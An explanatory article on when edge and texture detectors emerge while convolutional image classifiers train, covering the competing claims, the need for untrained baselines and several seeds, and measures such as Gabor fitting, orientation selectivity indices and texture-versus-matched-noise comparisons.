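# When Edge and Texture Detectors Appear During the Training of Image Classifiers

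## What is claimed about early features, and what would confirm or refute it?

A convolutional neural network processes images by applying the same small grids of numbers at every position. When used as an image classifier, it takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The numbers in the grids start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps until the scores agree with the labels people gave the training photographs. In the trained network, the first layer usually consists of detectors for edges and colour contrasts, and slightly later layers contain detectors for simple textures.

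In a popular account of training, a network that starts with random weights develops edge detectors first, then texture detectors, then detectors for parts of objects, and the layers near the input finish before the rest. This account combines several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### From a filter to a trained network

A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Take a 3×3 filter that has the same three weights in each row, and an image six pixels wide in which every row runs from light (10) to dark (0):

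```
Filter         Image (every row alike)     Output (every row alike)
1  0  -1
1  0  -1       10  10  10   0   0   0          0   30   30   0
1  0  -1
```

When the filter covers the first three columns, its left column adds 3 × 10 and its right column subtracts 3 × 10, so the output is 0. One pixel further on, its right column covers dark pixels and subtracts nothing, so the output is 30. The output is also 30 at the next position, then returns to 0 once the whole filter covers dark pixels. If light and dark are swapped, the two outputs of 30 become −30. If the image is rotated by ninety degrees, the boundary is horizontal and the output is 0 everywhere, because the 1 and the −1 in each row cancel. An edge detector is a unit that, like this filter, responds more to a change of brightness or colour along one orientation than to other patterns.

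The online textbook chapter artint.info's *Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that designers once chose the weights of filters like this by hand, whereas most are now learned. Its example is the Sobel–Feldman operators, a pair of filters for horizontal and vertical changes of brightness. D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of another online textbook, trains a filter with just two weights, which start at random values. The training data are an image with two vertical boundaries and the correct map of where those boundaries lie. The training procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In one run of the code, the squared error falls from 16.5 after the second correction to 0.27 after the tenth, and the weights end at 1.04 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 that produced the map.

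The toy example makes learning an edge filter look more inevitable than it is. Gradient descent can find the filter within ten corrections when it is given a picture of the edges, but a classifier gets feedback only on its category scores. Any edge filter in its first layer is a by-product of getting those scores right.

A layer applies many filters to the same input. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so a 3×3 filter in the first layer holds one 3×3 grid for each channel, 27 weights in all. Each of those grids is a spatial filter. Sliding the whole filter over the image produces one output channel, or feature map. A unit is one such output channel, treated as a single feature detector. The next layer slides its own filters over these feature maps. The receptive field of an output value is the part of the image that can affect it. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel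 at a time, it is 3×3 pixels in the first layer and 5×5 in the second. Because receptive fields grow with depth, deeper units can respond to larger patterns.

Random initialisation fills every filter with small random numbers, and the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines which ones. A step is one update of the weights from one batch of images, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 400 steps per epoch. Accuracy was 55% after the first epoch, already more than half of the final 91.5%, and approached 80% by step 2,000.

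A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at a given training step. Researchers compare checkpoints to find out when a detector formed, and the gaps between checkpoints limit how precisely they can date the change.

### What trained first layers contain

The best-catalogued example is InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Two families of filters make up most of its first layer. Gabor filters are striped patterns that fade out from the centre, and they are the usual model of an oriented edge or line detector. Colour-contrast detectors respond where one colour meets a roughly complementary one, such as blue and yellow. The same two families dominate the first layers of many other vision models.

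InceptionV1's Gabor filters and colour detectors are unusually messy compared with those of similar networks. This is probably because the training signal reached the first layer only weakly, since the network predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, two techniques that made deep networks much easier to train. If so, the quality of first-layer edge detectors depends on how well training works as well as on the images, and a result from one network may not hold for convolutional classifiers in general.

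Second-layer units in InceptionV1 include "complex" Gabor detectors, which respond to an edge of a given orientation whichever side is darker, and tolerate small shifts in its position. They do this by combining several first-layer filters of similar orientation, including pairs in which one filter is the negative of the other. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units prefer a single longer line, and a few respond to tiny curves or corners. Texture detectors, which respond to hatching and to coarse or fine patterns, also make up a large share of the units here for the first time. By the fifth layer, there are detectors for fur and for the boundaries of objects. People sorted these 1,056 units into families by inspecting them, so "texture detector" is a considered human judgement rather than a measurement, and some of the families are little more than categories of convenience.

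First-layer Gabor filters resemble the simple cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in the primary visual cortex (V1) in the late 1950s. Each of these cells responds mainly to edges and bars of one orientation.

Small networks can learn few recognizable edge filters. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained a classifier with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, reaching 75% accuracy. Its first-layer filters were patches of opposed colours, with few signs of oriented stripes. A claim about when edge filters appear doesn't apply to a network in which they hardly appear. This matters because much of the research on training dynamics uses CIFAR-10, which takes little compute to train on.

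### Two meanings of "early"

The phrase "early-stage features" can mean features in layers near the input, or features in any layer that appear within the first steps or epochs of training. A catalogue of InceptionV1's "early vision" is about early features in the first sense, since it covers the first five layers of a trained network. Frankle and colleagues studied the early phase of training, covering all the layers of ResNet-20 during the first 4,000 steps.

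Edge detectors may well form early in training, but this can't be inferred from their position in the early layers. A first-layer filter could keep changing until the end of training, and a deep layer could change a great deal in the first ten steps.

"Early in training" also has no agreed length. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) collects the durations that several studies have reported. On CIFAR images alone, the early phase lasts 10 to 20 epochs in one study, 25 to 100 in another and 40 to 60 in a third. The studies measured different things. One measured how long a score for ranking training examples stays valid, another how long the network remains sensitive to regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data), and the third how long interference with training does lasting damage. Frankle and colleagues found three sub-phases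 within the first ten epochs: about ten steps of abrupt change, a period of rapid accuracy gains until roughly step 500, and a third period in which everything slows down. A detector that forms in epoch 15 is therefore early by some of these definitions and late by others, so a claim that edges appear early should give a step number.

### Why researchers study checkpoints at all

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally, and most of it examines networks that have finished training. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed studying networks as they form, much as developmental biology explains an organism by following the key steps from the embryo onward. They hope that following each change in a network's internal structure during training will give researchers a better understanding of the final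 network than studying it only once it is complete.

The proposal gives a special role to phase transitions, which are sudden reorganisations of the network during training. Hoogland and colleagues give three reasons: these transitions occur in known cases, they should be easy to spot because measurable quantities change sharply, and they may recur across networks. The proposal is based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics in which a model can jump between qualitatively different configurations as it receives more data. In 2023, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that equating these jumps with the sudden changes in an ordinary training run was a conjecture.

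The proposal also has a safety motive. If researchers could detect when a structure forms and which weights hold it, they would know when and where to look for dangerous capabilities, and at best could intervene or stop the training run. John Wentworth, commenting on the proposal, argued that this understates the case, because gradual change gives observers time to extrapolate, so sudden changes are the ones they need to catch. Vanessa Kosoy broadly favoured the proposal but doubted that phase transitions should be central to it, and would have put more weight on explaining why networks generalise to new data.

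The proposal also lists ways the programme could fail. The first, which bears directly on edge detectors, is that only a few large structures may form in sudden transitions, while nearly everything else accumulates gradually, with no marker to date it by. First-layer edge filters are a good place to look because they are among the best understood structures in any network and anyone can plot them. There is also a more modest case for studying checkpoints that doesn't depend on the theory. A reader of the proposal quoted Naomi Saphra's advice that anyone who analyses a trained model should run the same analysis on several intermediate checkpoints, because it takes little effort and may overturn the conclusion.

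### Four claims

Four versions of the hypothesis are in circulation. The table states an observation that would support each and one that would refute it.

| Claim | Supporting observation | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: training creates the detectors | The detector measure rises clearly above the untrained baseline, in every seed | The same network scores as high with its random starting weights |
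| Timing: the detectors appear in a definable window | Onset dates agree across seeds, and most of the rise falls within a short stretch of training | Onset dates scatter widely across seeds, or the measure creeps upward throughout training |
| Order: edges precede textures | In each run, the edge measure passes its threshold at an earlier checkpoint than the texture measure | Textures come first, both arrive together, or the order flips when the thresholds move slightly |
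| Depth: shallow layers precede deep ones | Each layer reaches a given share of its final state before the layer after it | Deep layers get there first, or all layers get there together |

**Presence.** In a common wording of this claim, *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the filters of the lower layers as "empty" before training and as taking on their roles during it. "Empty" is slightly inaccurate, because an untrained filter contains random numbers and responds to images, and some random filters will prefer one orientation by chance. The presence claim therefore holds only if training increases edge detection beyond what the random filters already provided.

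There is good evidence that training changes the first layer a great deal, and in a consistent way. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the layer's "energy profile", which is how strongly its filters, taken together, respond to coarse, intermediate and fine detail in image patches. In VGG11, an 11-layer classifier, networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds ended with almost identical profiles (correlation 0.99). The correlation between the trained profile and the random starting one was about zero (−0.13, standard deviation 0.18). This does not establish that individual units become edge detectors, because the energy profile describes only the set of filters as a whole. Mixing the filters with each other by a rotation could turn tidy edge detectors into blurred combinations without changing the profile.

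The small CIFAR-10 network offers a more direct comparison. Leutenegger scored each first-layer filter by how far its strongest spatial frequency stands out above the average, as it would in a striped pattern. Trained filters averaged 1.99 (standard deviation 0.52) and untrained ones 1.73 (0.45). The difference is small relative to the spread, and Leutenegger concludes that training did not make the filters markedly more Gabor-like. However, overlapping spreads do not prove that the two averages are equal, and the score is a crude measure of edge detection. The presence claim is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted for this network.

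Good classification accuracy does not show that a network has trained edge detectors in its first layer, because a network can classify well without them. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of deep VGG networks at its random starting values and trained only the other layers, performance hardly changed, because the later layers learned weights that made up for the random filters.

A claim about when a detector appears needs a definition of onset, for example the first checkpoint at which the measure exceeds the untrained baseline by a set amount. People tend to conflate two parts of the claim, that the detector appears abruptly within a run and that it appears at the same point in different runs. A detector could appear abruptly in every run but at a different point in training each time.

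Research on language models provides an example of each outcome. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by copying whatever followed it the first time. For six training set-ups, each run with three seeds, the estimated emergence points agreed closely, and a single formula predicted them for all the seeds. Agreement like this would support a timing claim. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses Pythia, a family of language models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes with ten random starts each. Some capabilities in these models emerged sharply but at random. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports a result between these two. Development followed a similar overall course across four seeds, but the boundaries between stages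 shifted by small amounts. Whether a small shift counts against a timing claim depends on how wide a window the claim allowed, so the width has to be part of the claim. None of these studies concerns image classifiers, and they don't support any particular time for edge filters to appear.

A clean test of whether edge detectors appear before texture detectors compares the two within the same layer, or shows that the gap between them is larger than depth alone would produce. Comparing edge detectors in the first layer with texture detectors in the third, where InceptionV1 has many of them, is not enough. Shallow layers may develop faster than deep ones for reasons unrelated to their content, in which case any first-layer feature would appear earlier, whether or not it detected edges.

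The wiring of a trained network also doesn't establish the order in which its features formed. In InceptionV1, curve and line detectors draw on Gabor filters in earlier layers. But training adjusts all the layers at every step, so a curve detector and the edge filters that feed it can sharpen together and end up with the same wiring as if the edge filters had formed first.

**Depth.** "Precede" can mean that shallow layers start to change first or that they finish first, and a layer may do one without the other. The better-known finding, bottom-up convergence, is that layers near the input reach their final state before deeper ones do. This can hold even if all layers begin to change at the first step. The usual explanation is that deep layers cannot settle while their inputs are still shifting. This explanation has some merit, but deep layers in the frozen-layer experiment learned well on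 top of random filters, so they do not have to wait for edge detectors. They may instead need a first layer that stays fixed.

The timing and order claims depend on the presence claim, because if edge and texture detectors do not form, their appearance cannot be dated or ordered. The depth claim could still be true, because layers can settle in sequence whatever they contain. The presence claim could also be true while the other three are false, if edge and texture detectors developed slowly and together in every layer.

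### What a fair test needs

A claim about early features first needs an untrained baseline, because methods of analysis can find convincing structure in random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which the standard brain-scan analysis of the time found apparently significant activity in a dead salmon that was shown photographs of people. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a random language model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with better than trivial accuracy. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for how well a verbal description fits a feature were similar for trained and randomised language models. A fair test runs the same analysis on the same architecture with random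 weights, and counts only the amount by which the trained network's result exceeds the random one's.

Frankle and colleagues found that the average size of the weights grows quickly during the first 500 steps of training. A measure of edge detection that increases with weight size would rise over those steps even if no filter had changed shape. To compare trained edge filters with untrained ones, researchers must either use a measure that ignores overall scale or first rescale the untrained weights to match.

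Several seeds are necessary because a pattern seen in a single run may be due to its starting weights. Five seeds, the number Frankle and colleagues used, are enough to show that onset times vary widely, if they do. Agreement among five runs is weaker evidence that onset times vary little. Showing that edge detectors always appear first takes more runs than showing that they usually do.

Finally, the criterion has to be fixed beforehand, because an analyst who can choose the measure, threshold and layer after seeing the curves can place an onset almost anywhere. Comparisons with V1 show how much such choices matter. In the study of the small CIFAR-10 network, Leutenegger compared first-layer responses with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures, and the untrained network matched V1 better than the trained one did (0.053 against 0.022 on a correlation scale). This advantage disappeared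 when the test images had the same resolution as the training images. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, then re-ran the comparison on networks of the same design in 28 defensible ways. The untrained network matched V1 better in five analyses and the trained one in nine, while the other fourteen showed no clear difference. The trained network matched better under a method specified in writing before the main analysis, and did so again in a second set of brain scans.

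Resemblance to V1 does not measure edge detection, and Leutenegger acknowledges that the plan was never publicly registered and that some of the results were known before the main run. Still, the same scans and the same kind of network led to opposite conclusions depending on choices that would each have looked reasonable in a methods section. Psychologists faced this problem during their field's replication crisis and responded with pre-registration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. For a study of edge detectors, a short plan would name the measure and its threshold, the layers, the number of seeds and the training steps at which to save the network.

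## How can one tell that a unit detects an edge or a texture?

Researchers use five kinds of measure to decide what a unit detects. Two examine the filter itself, by inspecting its weights or fitting a Gabor function to it. The other three record the unit's responses to gratings, to edges and noise, or to textures and noise. The measures can give different results for the same unit, and if they do, they will also give different points in training at which it became a detector.

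### Inspecting the weights

The simplest method is to plot each filter's weights as a small picture and have a person describe what it shows, such as "diagonal edge, orange to blue". This works in the first layer, where each filter can be drawn in colour. In the second layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, each filter reads 64 channels, so no single picture represents it.

Even in the first layer, a picture of a unit's weights shows only the pattern that activates the unit most strongly for a given contrast. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) analyses units that compute a weighted sum and then apply a fixed function to it, as most units in image classifiers do. The output of such a unit stays the same under any change to the image whose weighted sum is zero. For example, a 3×3 filter with 1, 0, −1 in each row gives 30 when the left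 column of the patch is light (10) and the right column is dark (0), even if a bright white line runs down the middle column. The filter therefore responds equally to many patches that don't look like edges, although its weights look like a pure edge detector.

An observer can also see order where there is little. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) cites a large survey of learned 3×3 filters in which most seemed random or defunct and only a small share useful. Tidy examples picked from thousands of such filters are therefore unrepresentative.

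*CNN Filter DB* (2022) uses statistics instead of visual inspection. It rescales 3×3 filters and splits them into principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation among them. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and saved every ten epochs, the amounts of each pattern roughly followed a bell curve at the start and moved away from it during training. This shows that the filters changed as a population, but not that any of them became an edge detector.

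### Fitting a Gabor function

A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope:

```
G(x, y) = C · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πνx + ψ)
```

The coordinates x and y have their origin at the centre of the pattern, and their axes are turned by an angle θ. C sets the contrast, σ the size of the envelope and ν the number of stripes per pixel. The phase ψ determines whether the centre falls on a stripe or on the boundary between two stripes. A program searches for the values that best fit the function to the filter's weights. It returns the fitted orientation and a measure of fit, usually a correlation or R² (the share of the variation in the weights that the function accounts for). Neither result depends on the overall size of the weights, because C scales with it. This helps when comparing checkpoints, since weights grow quickly in the first few hundred steps.

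A Gabor function can fit a filter well even if the filter has no orientation, because when ν is close to zero the wave is flat and the function becomes a round blob. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, fitted three functions to each 9×9 first-layer filter and kept the best R²: a Gabor, a plain blob, and a blob surrounded by a ring of opposite sign. Their network predicts the responses of neurons in mouse visual cortex rather than classifying images. The score suits their purpose, which was to find out how closely the filters resemble those of early vision, but it would fail as a measure of edge detection because a blob with no orientation can score 1.

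A layer's average fit can also mislead, because a mediocre average can come from a layer of mediocre Gabors or from a mixture of excellent Gabors and filters of another kind. In *LGN-CNN* (2019), first-layer filters of an ordinary convolutional network had a mean correlation of 71.62% with their fitted Gabors, compared with 93.50% in a network with one extra filter in front of that layer. However, the second fit used the filters after combining them with the extra one, and this step may itself have smoothed them. *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs* describes a network with a similar extra stage and a mean correlation of 89.14%. Without that stage, round blobs appeared among the oriented filters.

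A filter that fits a Gabor function poorly can also be an edge detector. *Are Gabor Kernels Optimal for Iris Recognition?* (2020) reports that the smallest filters in an iris-recognition network came to look like edge detectors but lacked the properties of a Gabor function, appearing as flat, tilted planes in a three-dimensional plot. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) instead uses derivatives of a Gaussian, which describe a smoothed change in brightness without requiring stripes. Replacing the learned filters of one type of deep network with these idealised versions reduced accuracy only slightly.

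Gabor fitting is of little use for 3×3 filters. The function above has seven adjustable values, including the two coordinates of the centre, and a 3×3 grid has only nine weights, so many random grids will fit well.

### The chance level for a 3×3 filter

For 3×3 filters there is a simpler measure, and its chance level can be worked out exactly. Start by subtracting the mean of the nine weights from each of them. The results must sum to zero, so once eight are known the ninth is fixed, and the filter lies in a space of eight dimensions. Two of these dimensions hold the oriented gradients:

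```
1  0  -1        1   1   1
1  0  -1        0   0   0
1  0  -1       -1  -1  -1
```

Mixing a horizontal and a vertical gradient in different proportions gives a gradient at any angle. A filter's energy is the sum of its squared weights, and its edge share is the fraction of that energy in the space spanned by these two gradients.

If the starting weights are independent draws from the same bell curve, no direction in the eight-dimensional space is more likely than any other. Each dimension then holds an eighth of the filter's energy on average, so the edge share averages 2/8, or 25%, before any training.

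The spread around that average follows from grouping the eight dimensions into four pairs, one of which is the edge pair. The energy in each pair follows an exponential distribution, so the pairs' shares of the total are distributed like the pieces of a stick broken at three random points. If the first piece is the edge pair's share, it is at least e only when all three breaks fall beyond e, which has probability (1−e)³. For e = 0.5 this is 1/8, so one random filter in eight has at least half its energy in the edge pair. The probability is 0.008 for e = 0.8 and 0.001 for e = 0.9.

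A first layer with 64 colour filters contains 192 spatial filters. Before training, about 24 of them would pass a threshold of one half, and one or two would pass 0.8. If each colour filter is scored as a whole, the average stays at 25%, but only about 3% of random filters reach one half because the share now covers 6 dimensions out of 24. These figures are approximate for initialisation schemes that draw weights from a flat distribution instead of a bell curve.

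The result also depends on what counts as an edge. The Sobel–Feldman filter, which gives the middle row double weight, has an edge share of 89%. A filter with −1, 2, −1 in each row responds strongly to vertical lines but has an edge share of zero. A broader definition would include it, but can easily become too broad. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) uses a fixed set of 16 edge filters in various orientations, which together span all eight dimensions of the space of mean-centred 3×3 filters. If any combination of those 16 counted as an edge, every mean-centred 3×3 filter would have an edge share of 100%, whether trained or not.

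### Probing with gratings

A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. The experimenter shows the network gratings at several orientations and records the unit's response r(θ) at each angle θ. These responses form the unit's tuning curve. The orientation selectivity index reduces the curve to one number:

```
OSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)
```

Each response is represented by an arrow of length r(θ) that points at twice the angle of the grating. The index is the length of the arrows' vector sum divided by the sum of their lengths. Doubling the angle is necessary because a grating turned by 180 degrees has the same orientation as before. Doubling also makes the arrows for perpendicular orientations point in opposite directions, so equal responses to them cancel. A unit that responds equally at all angles scores 0, and one that responds at a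 single angle scores 1.

For example, a unit might have responses of 10, 4, 2 and 4 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Doubling the angles makes the arrows of length 10 and 2 point in opposite directions, so they combine into one of length 8. The two arrows of length 4 cancel. The responses add up to 20, so the index is 8/20 = 0.40.

The formula requires responses that are never negative. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) studies vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let information pass between all of them from the first layer. Activations in these networks can be negative, so the study first subtracts each unit's lowest response from all of its responses. The four responses above become 8, 2, 0 and 2, and the index rises to 8/12 = 0.67, although the unit is the same. The effect is greatest for units with hardly any preference. For example, responses of 101,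 100, 100 and 100 give an index of 0.0025 before the subtraction and 1 after it.

Other authors use the same name for a different formula. *A Bayes-Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity* (2026) compares only two responses, the one at the preferred orientation and the one at right angles to it. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, list a further variant, which divides by the preferred response alone. For the same four responses, the results are:

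| Index | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All angles, original responses | 8 / 20 | 0.40 |
| All angles, after subtracting the minimum | 8 / 12 | 0.67 |
| Two angles, difference over sum | (10 − 2) / (10 + 2) | 0.67 |
| Two angles, difference over preferred response | (10 − 2) / 10 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.5 would reject this unit under the first definition and accept it under the other three.

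Mazurek and colleagues tested the indices on simulated neurons whose true selectivity they knew. When responses were noisy and the neurons had no true selectivity, the two-angle index sometimes reached about 0.5, because the largest response counts as "preferred" even when it is largest by chance. The index that uses all angles stayed close to zero, but it cannot average exactly zero because any variation between angles raises it. A trained network's index should therefore be compared with the untrained network's. According to *FreezeNet* (2020), earlier work had shown that convolutional filters with random weights are orientation selective.

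A test with gratings also has to account for phase, the alignment of the stripes with the filter. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* describes a test of first-layer convolutional units using gratings at eight orientations whose stripes repeat every three pixels. For each orientation, the study kept the response at the best phase. Averaging over phases fails for a filter without a rectifier (the step that sets negative outputs to zero), because moving the stripes by half a cycle reverses the sign of the output, so the average is zero. Mohan and colleagues avoid this problem by squaring the responses at four phases, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

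Testing with a single stripe width can miss units altogether. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* reports that units in standard convolutional networks prefer much finer gratings than units in networks trained partly on blurred images. Preferred width thus depends on training, and it may also shift during training. If it does, an analyst who tests only one width could mistake the point when a unit came to prefer that width for the onset of orientation selectivity.

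Even a well-chosen set of gratings measures only a unit's orientation preference, so edge detectors, line detectors and filters for fine stripes can all score highly.

### Counting selective units

Mohan and colleagues count selective units with a permutation test, which compares a unit's index with the values it would have if orientations were assigned to its responses at random. Their gratings cover 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe frequencies, and for each unit they keep the frequency with the highest index. Choosing the best of five inflates the index, so they make the same choice in the shuffled data. They shuffle the orientation labels on all five tuning curves, recalculate the five indices and keep the highest, and they repeat this many times. The p-value is the number of shuffles with an index at least as high as the real one, plus one, divided by the total number of shuffles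 plus one. A unit counts as selective if p is below 0.05.

The test corrects the worst effect of subtracting the minimum. A unit that responds slightly more at one angle and equally at the other 35 has an index of 1, but its index is also 1 after every shuffle, so its p-value is 1 and it fails the test. To pass, a unit must respond similarly at neighbouring angles, so that shuffling breaks up the pattern.

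This requirement may be too easy to meet, because many units could pass with preferences too weak to matter. Turning a grating by five degrees barely changes the image, so even a random filter tends to have a smooth tuning curve. A trained network also responds the same way to the same image every time, so no noise hides a weak preference. The 5% threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many units would pass without training, and it is better to count how many pass in an untrained network. Mohan and colleagues compare against an untrained network when they follow a transformer across checkpoints.

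Another way to count selective units is to fit a curve to each unit's responses. *TAVAE* (2026), which models the visual cortex with a different type of network, classes a unit as selective if a smooth curve with one peak fits its responses better than a flat line does, by at least 0.5 in R². By this criterion, 1,415 of 1,799 units were selective. R² depends on the shape of the tuning curve, not its height, so this count can include units with only faint preferences. Reporting the index without subtraction alongside the count would reveal them.

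### Classifying edges against noise

For the next measure, Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, generated small patches containing an edge between two randomly coloured halves, and an equal number of patches of random noise. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a single unit, which can compute only a weighted sum, to tell 45-degree edges from noise. After 1,000 updates, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. A small network with three filters feeding an output reached 99.9%.

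The single unit fails because the task counts a patch as an edge whichever half is lighter and whatever the colours. A weighted sum that is high for a light-to-dark edge is low for a dark-to-light one, so no threshold on it can separate all the edges from the noise.

Le and Kayal then tested units in the first five convolutional layers of a trained VGG-16 on 10,000 edges and 10,000 noise patches at each angle. They counted an activation above a threshold as a prediction of an edge. They chose the best threshold for each unit using the test images, so the results are upper bounds. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best unit in each layer.

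| Layer | 0° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 135° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 97.7 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| 4 | 96.8 | 93.1 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 94.1 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| 5 | 88.7 | 87.7 | 82.2 | 89.3 | 92.5 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 82.5 |

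Overall, 60.9% of units did better than chance at at least one orientation, and 18.0% reached 75% accuracy. The network was trained on ImageNet according to the paper's text, but on CIFAR-10 according to the table's caption.

Le and Kayal conclude that units in the second layer do not spontaneously learn to represent edges. This is a much harsher conclusion than people reach by looking at early filters, mostly because of how edge detection is defined. An ideal detector for light-to-dark edges that never responds to noise would find half of the edges and reject all of the noise, so its accuracy would be 75%. Random colours lower the highest possible accuracy further, because red may increase across an edge while green decreases. A best score of about 60% is therefore compatible with a layer full of ordinary edge detectors, each tuned to one direction of change and one combination of colours.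 Le and Kayal found such filters when they plotted the first layer of another network, including a pair for 135-degree edges with opposite colour transitions.

Depth is also confounded with receptive field size. Units in the second layer of VGG-16 have receptive fields of only 5×5 pixels. In a modified VGG with larger first-layer filters, trained on CIFAR-10, second-layer receptive fields are 9×9 pixels, and Le and Kayal report an accuracy of 84.8% for that layer. Training the same network on images with shifted colours raised the accuracy to 94.0%. The low scores in the table therefore apply to one architecture and one training recipe, and second layers can score higher with others.

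A unit could also score well without detecting edges if it responds to smooth areas, because each half of an edge patch can be smooth, while noise changes from pixel to pixel. Many of the third-layer units showed no preference for any orientation, which fits this explanation, but a unit that detects edges at all angles would look the same. Tuning the threshold also biases the scores upward. Setting it above every activation labels all the patches as noise and guarantees 50%, so a tuned score can't fall below chance. Le and Kayal did not run the test on an untrained VGG-16, so the table doesn't show how much of any score came from training.

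### Comparing textures with matched noise

A texture detector responds to a repeated local pattern wherever it appears in the image, and the pattern's frequency content doesn't fully explain the response. The second condition excludes edge filters. Corduroy has many parallel stripes of similar width, so a Gabor filter of the right width and orientation responds to it all over the image. A unit that responds more strongly to corduroy than to gravel therefore isn't necessarily a texture detector.

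The usual solution is to compare the texture with a noise image that has the same frequency content. Any image is a sum of gratings, each with its own strength and phase. Randomising the phases while keeping the strengths preserves the amount of each orientation and stripe width, but destroys the alignment that forms pebbles or threads. According to *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, neurons in V1 on average respond equally to textures and to such noise, while neurons in V2, the next visual area, respond more to the textures.

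Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020), in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*, applied this comparison to AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. They used 15 families of texture with 15 samples each, and a noise image for every sample. For each unit they calculated a modulation index:

```
M = (response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)
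```

Responses of 6 and 4 give 0.2. The study compared each average with the middle 95% of a null distribution to judge whether it was larger than chance would produce. It also repeated its comparison with V2 using random weights, which made the match worse. A unit may respond to one sample only because of a particular pebble in a particular place, so it is important to average over many samples of a family.

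*Self-Supervised Learning of a Biologically-Inspired Visual Texture Model* (2020) shows why matched noise matters. A model trained on natural textures classified them with 67.4% accuracy. The same model trained on phase-scrambled versions, which contain only frequency information, still reached 51.5% and did well on some texture families. Without matched noise, a texture measure could therefore rise as soon as edge filters form, making the two kinds of detector seem to appear together.

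Matched noise does not completely remove the problem. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* points out that naturalistic textures contain sharp edges, lines and contours that are largely absent from the noise. An edge detector with a high threshold might respond to the sharp edges but not to the noise, and so be mistaken for a texture detector. Any test of whether edge detectors appear before texture detectors needs to rule this out, for example by checking whether the unit also responds strongly to a single edge.

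The result depends on which textures the experimenter picks. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* used only the five families that had produced the highest average index in V2 in an earlier experiment. The V1 average for these five in the earlier recordings was also slightly above zero (0.03). In new recordings from awake animals, the V2 average fell from 0.22 to 0.09, possibly in part because the families had been selected for their high scores. Similarly, choosing textures that produce a high index in the final network would favour late checkpoints.

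The formula can give undefined or misleading values in artificial networks. If a unit is silent for both images, the index is undefined, and *Inference via sparse coding in a hierarchical vision model* describes discarding such pairs. A unit whose response is 0.001 to the texture and 0 to the noise has an index of 1, the maximum for non-negative responses. Before the rectifier, where responses can be negative, values of 3 and −2 give an index of 5. These cases are easy to handle, but they have to be handled the same way at every checkpoint.

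### When single units are the wrong objects

All these measures score one filter or unit at a time, but a network need not store each detector in a single unit. One unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, and a combination of units may represent a pattern that none of them detects alone.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for such combinations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a larger dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of the layer's units, meaning a combination of those units in fixed proportions. Gorton trained a separate autoencoder for each of the first five layers of InceptionV1, each with two to eight times as many features as the units it covered.

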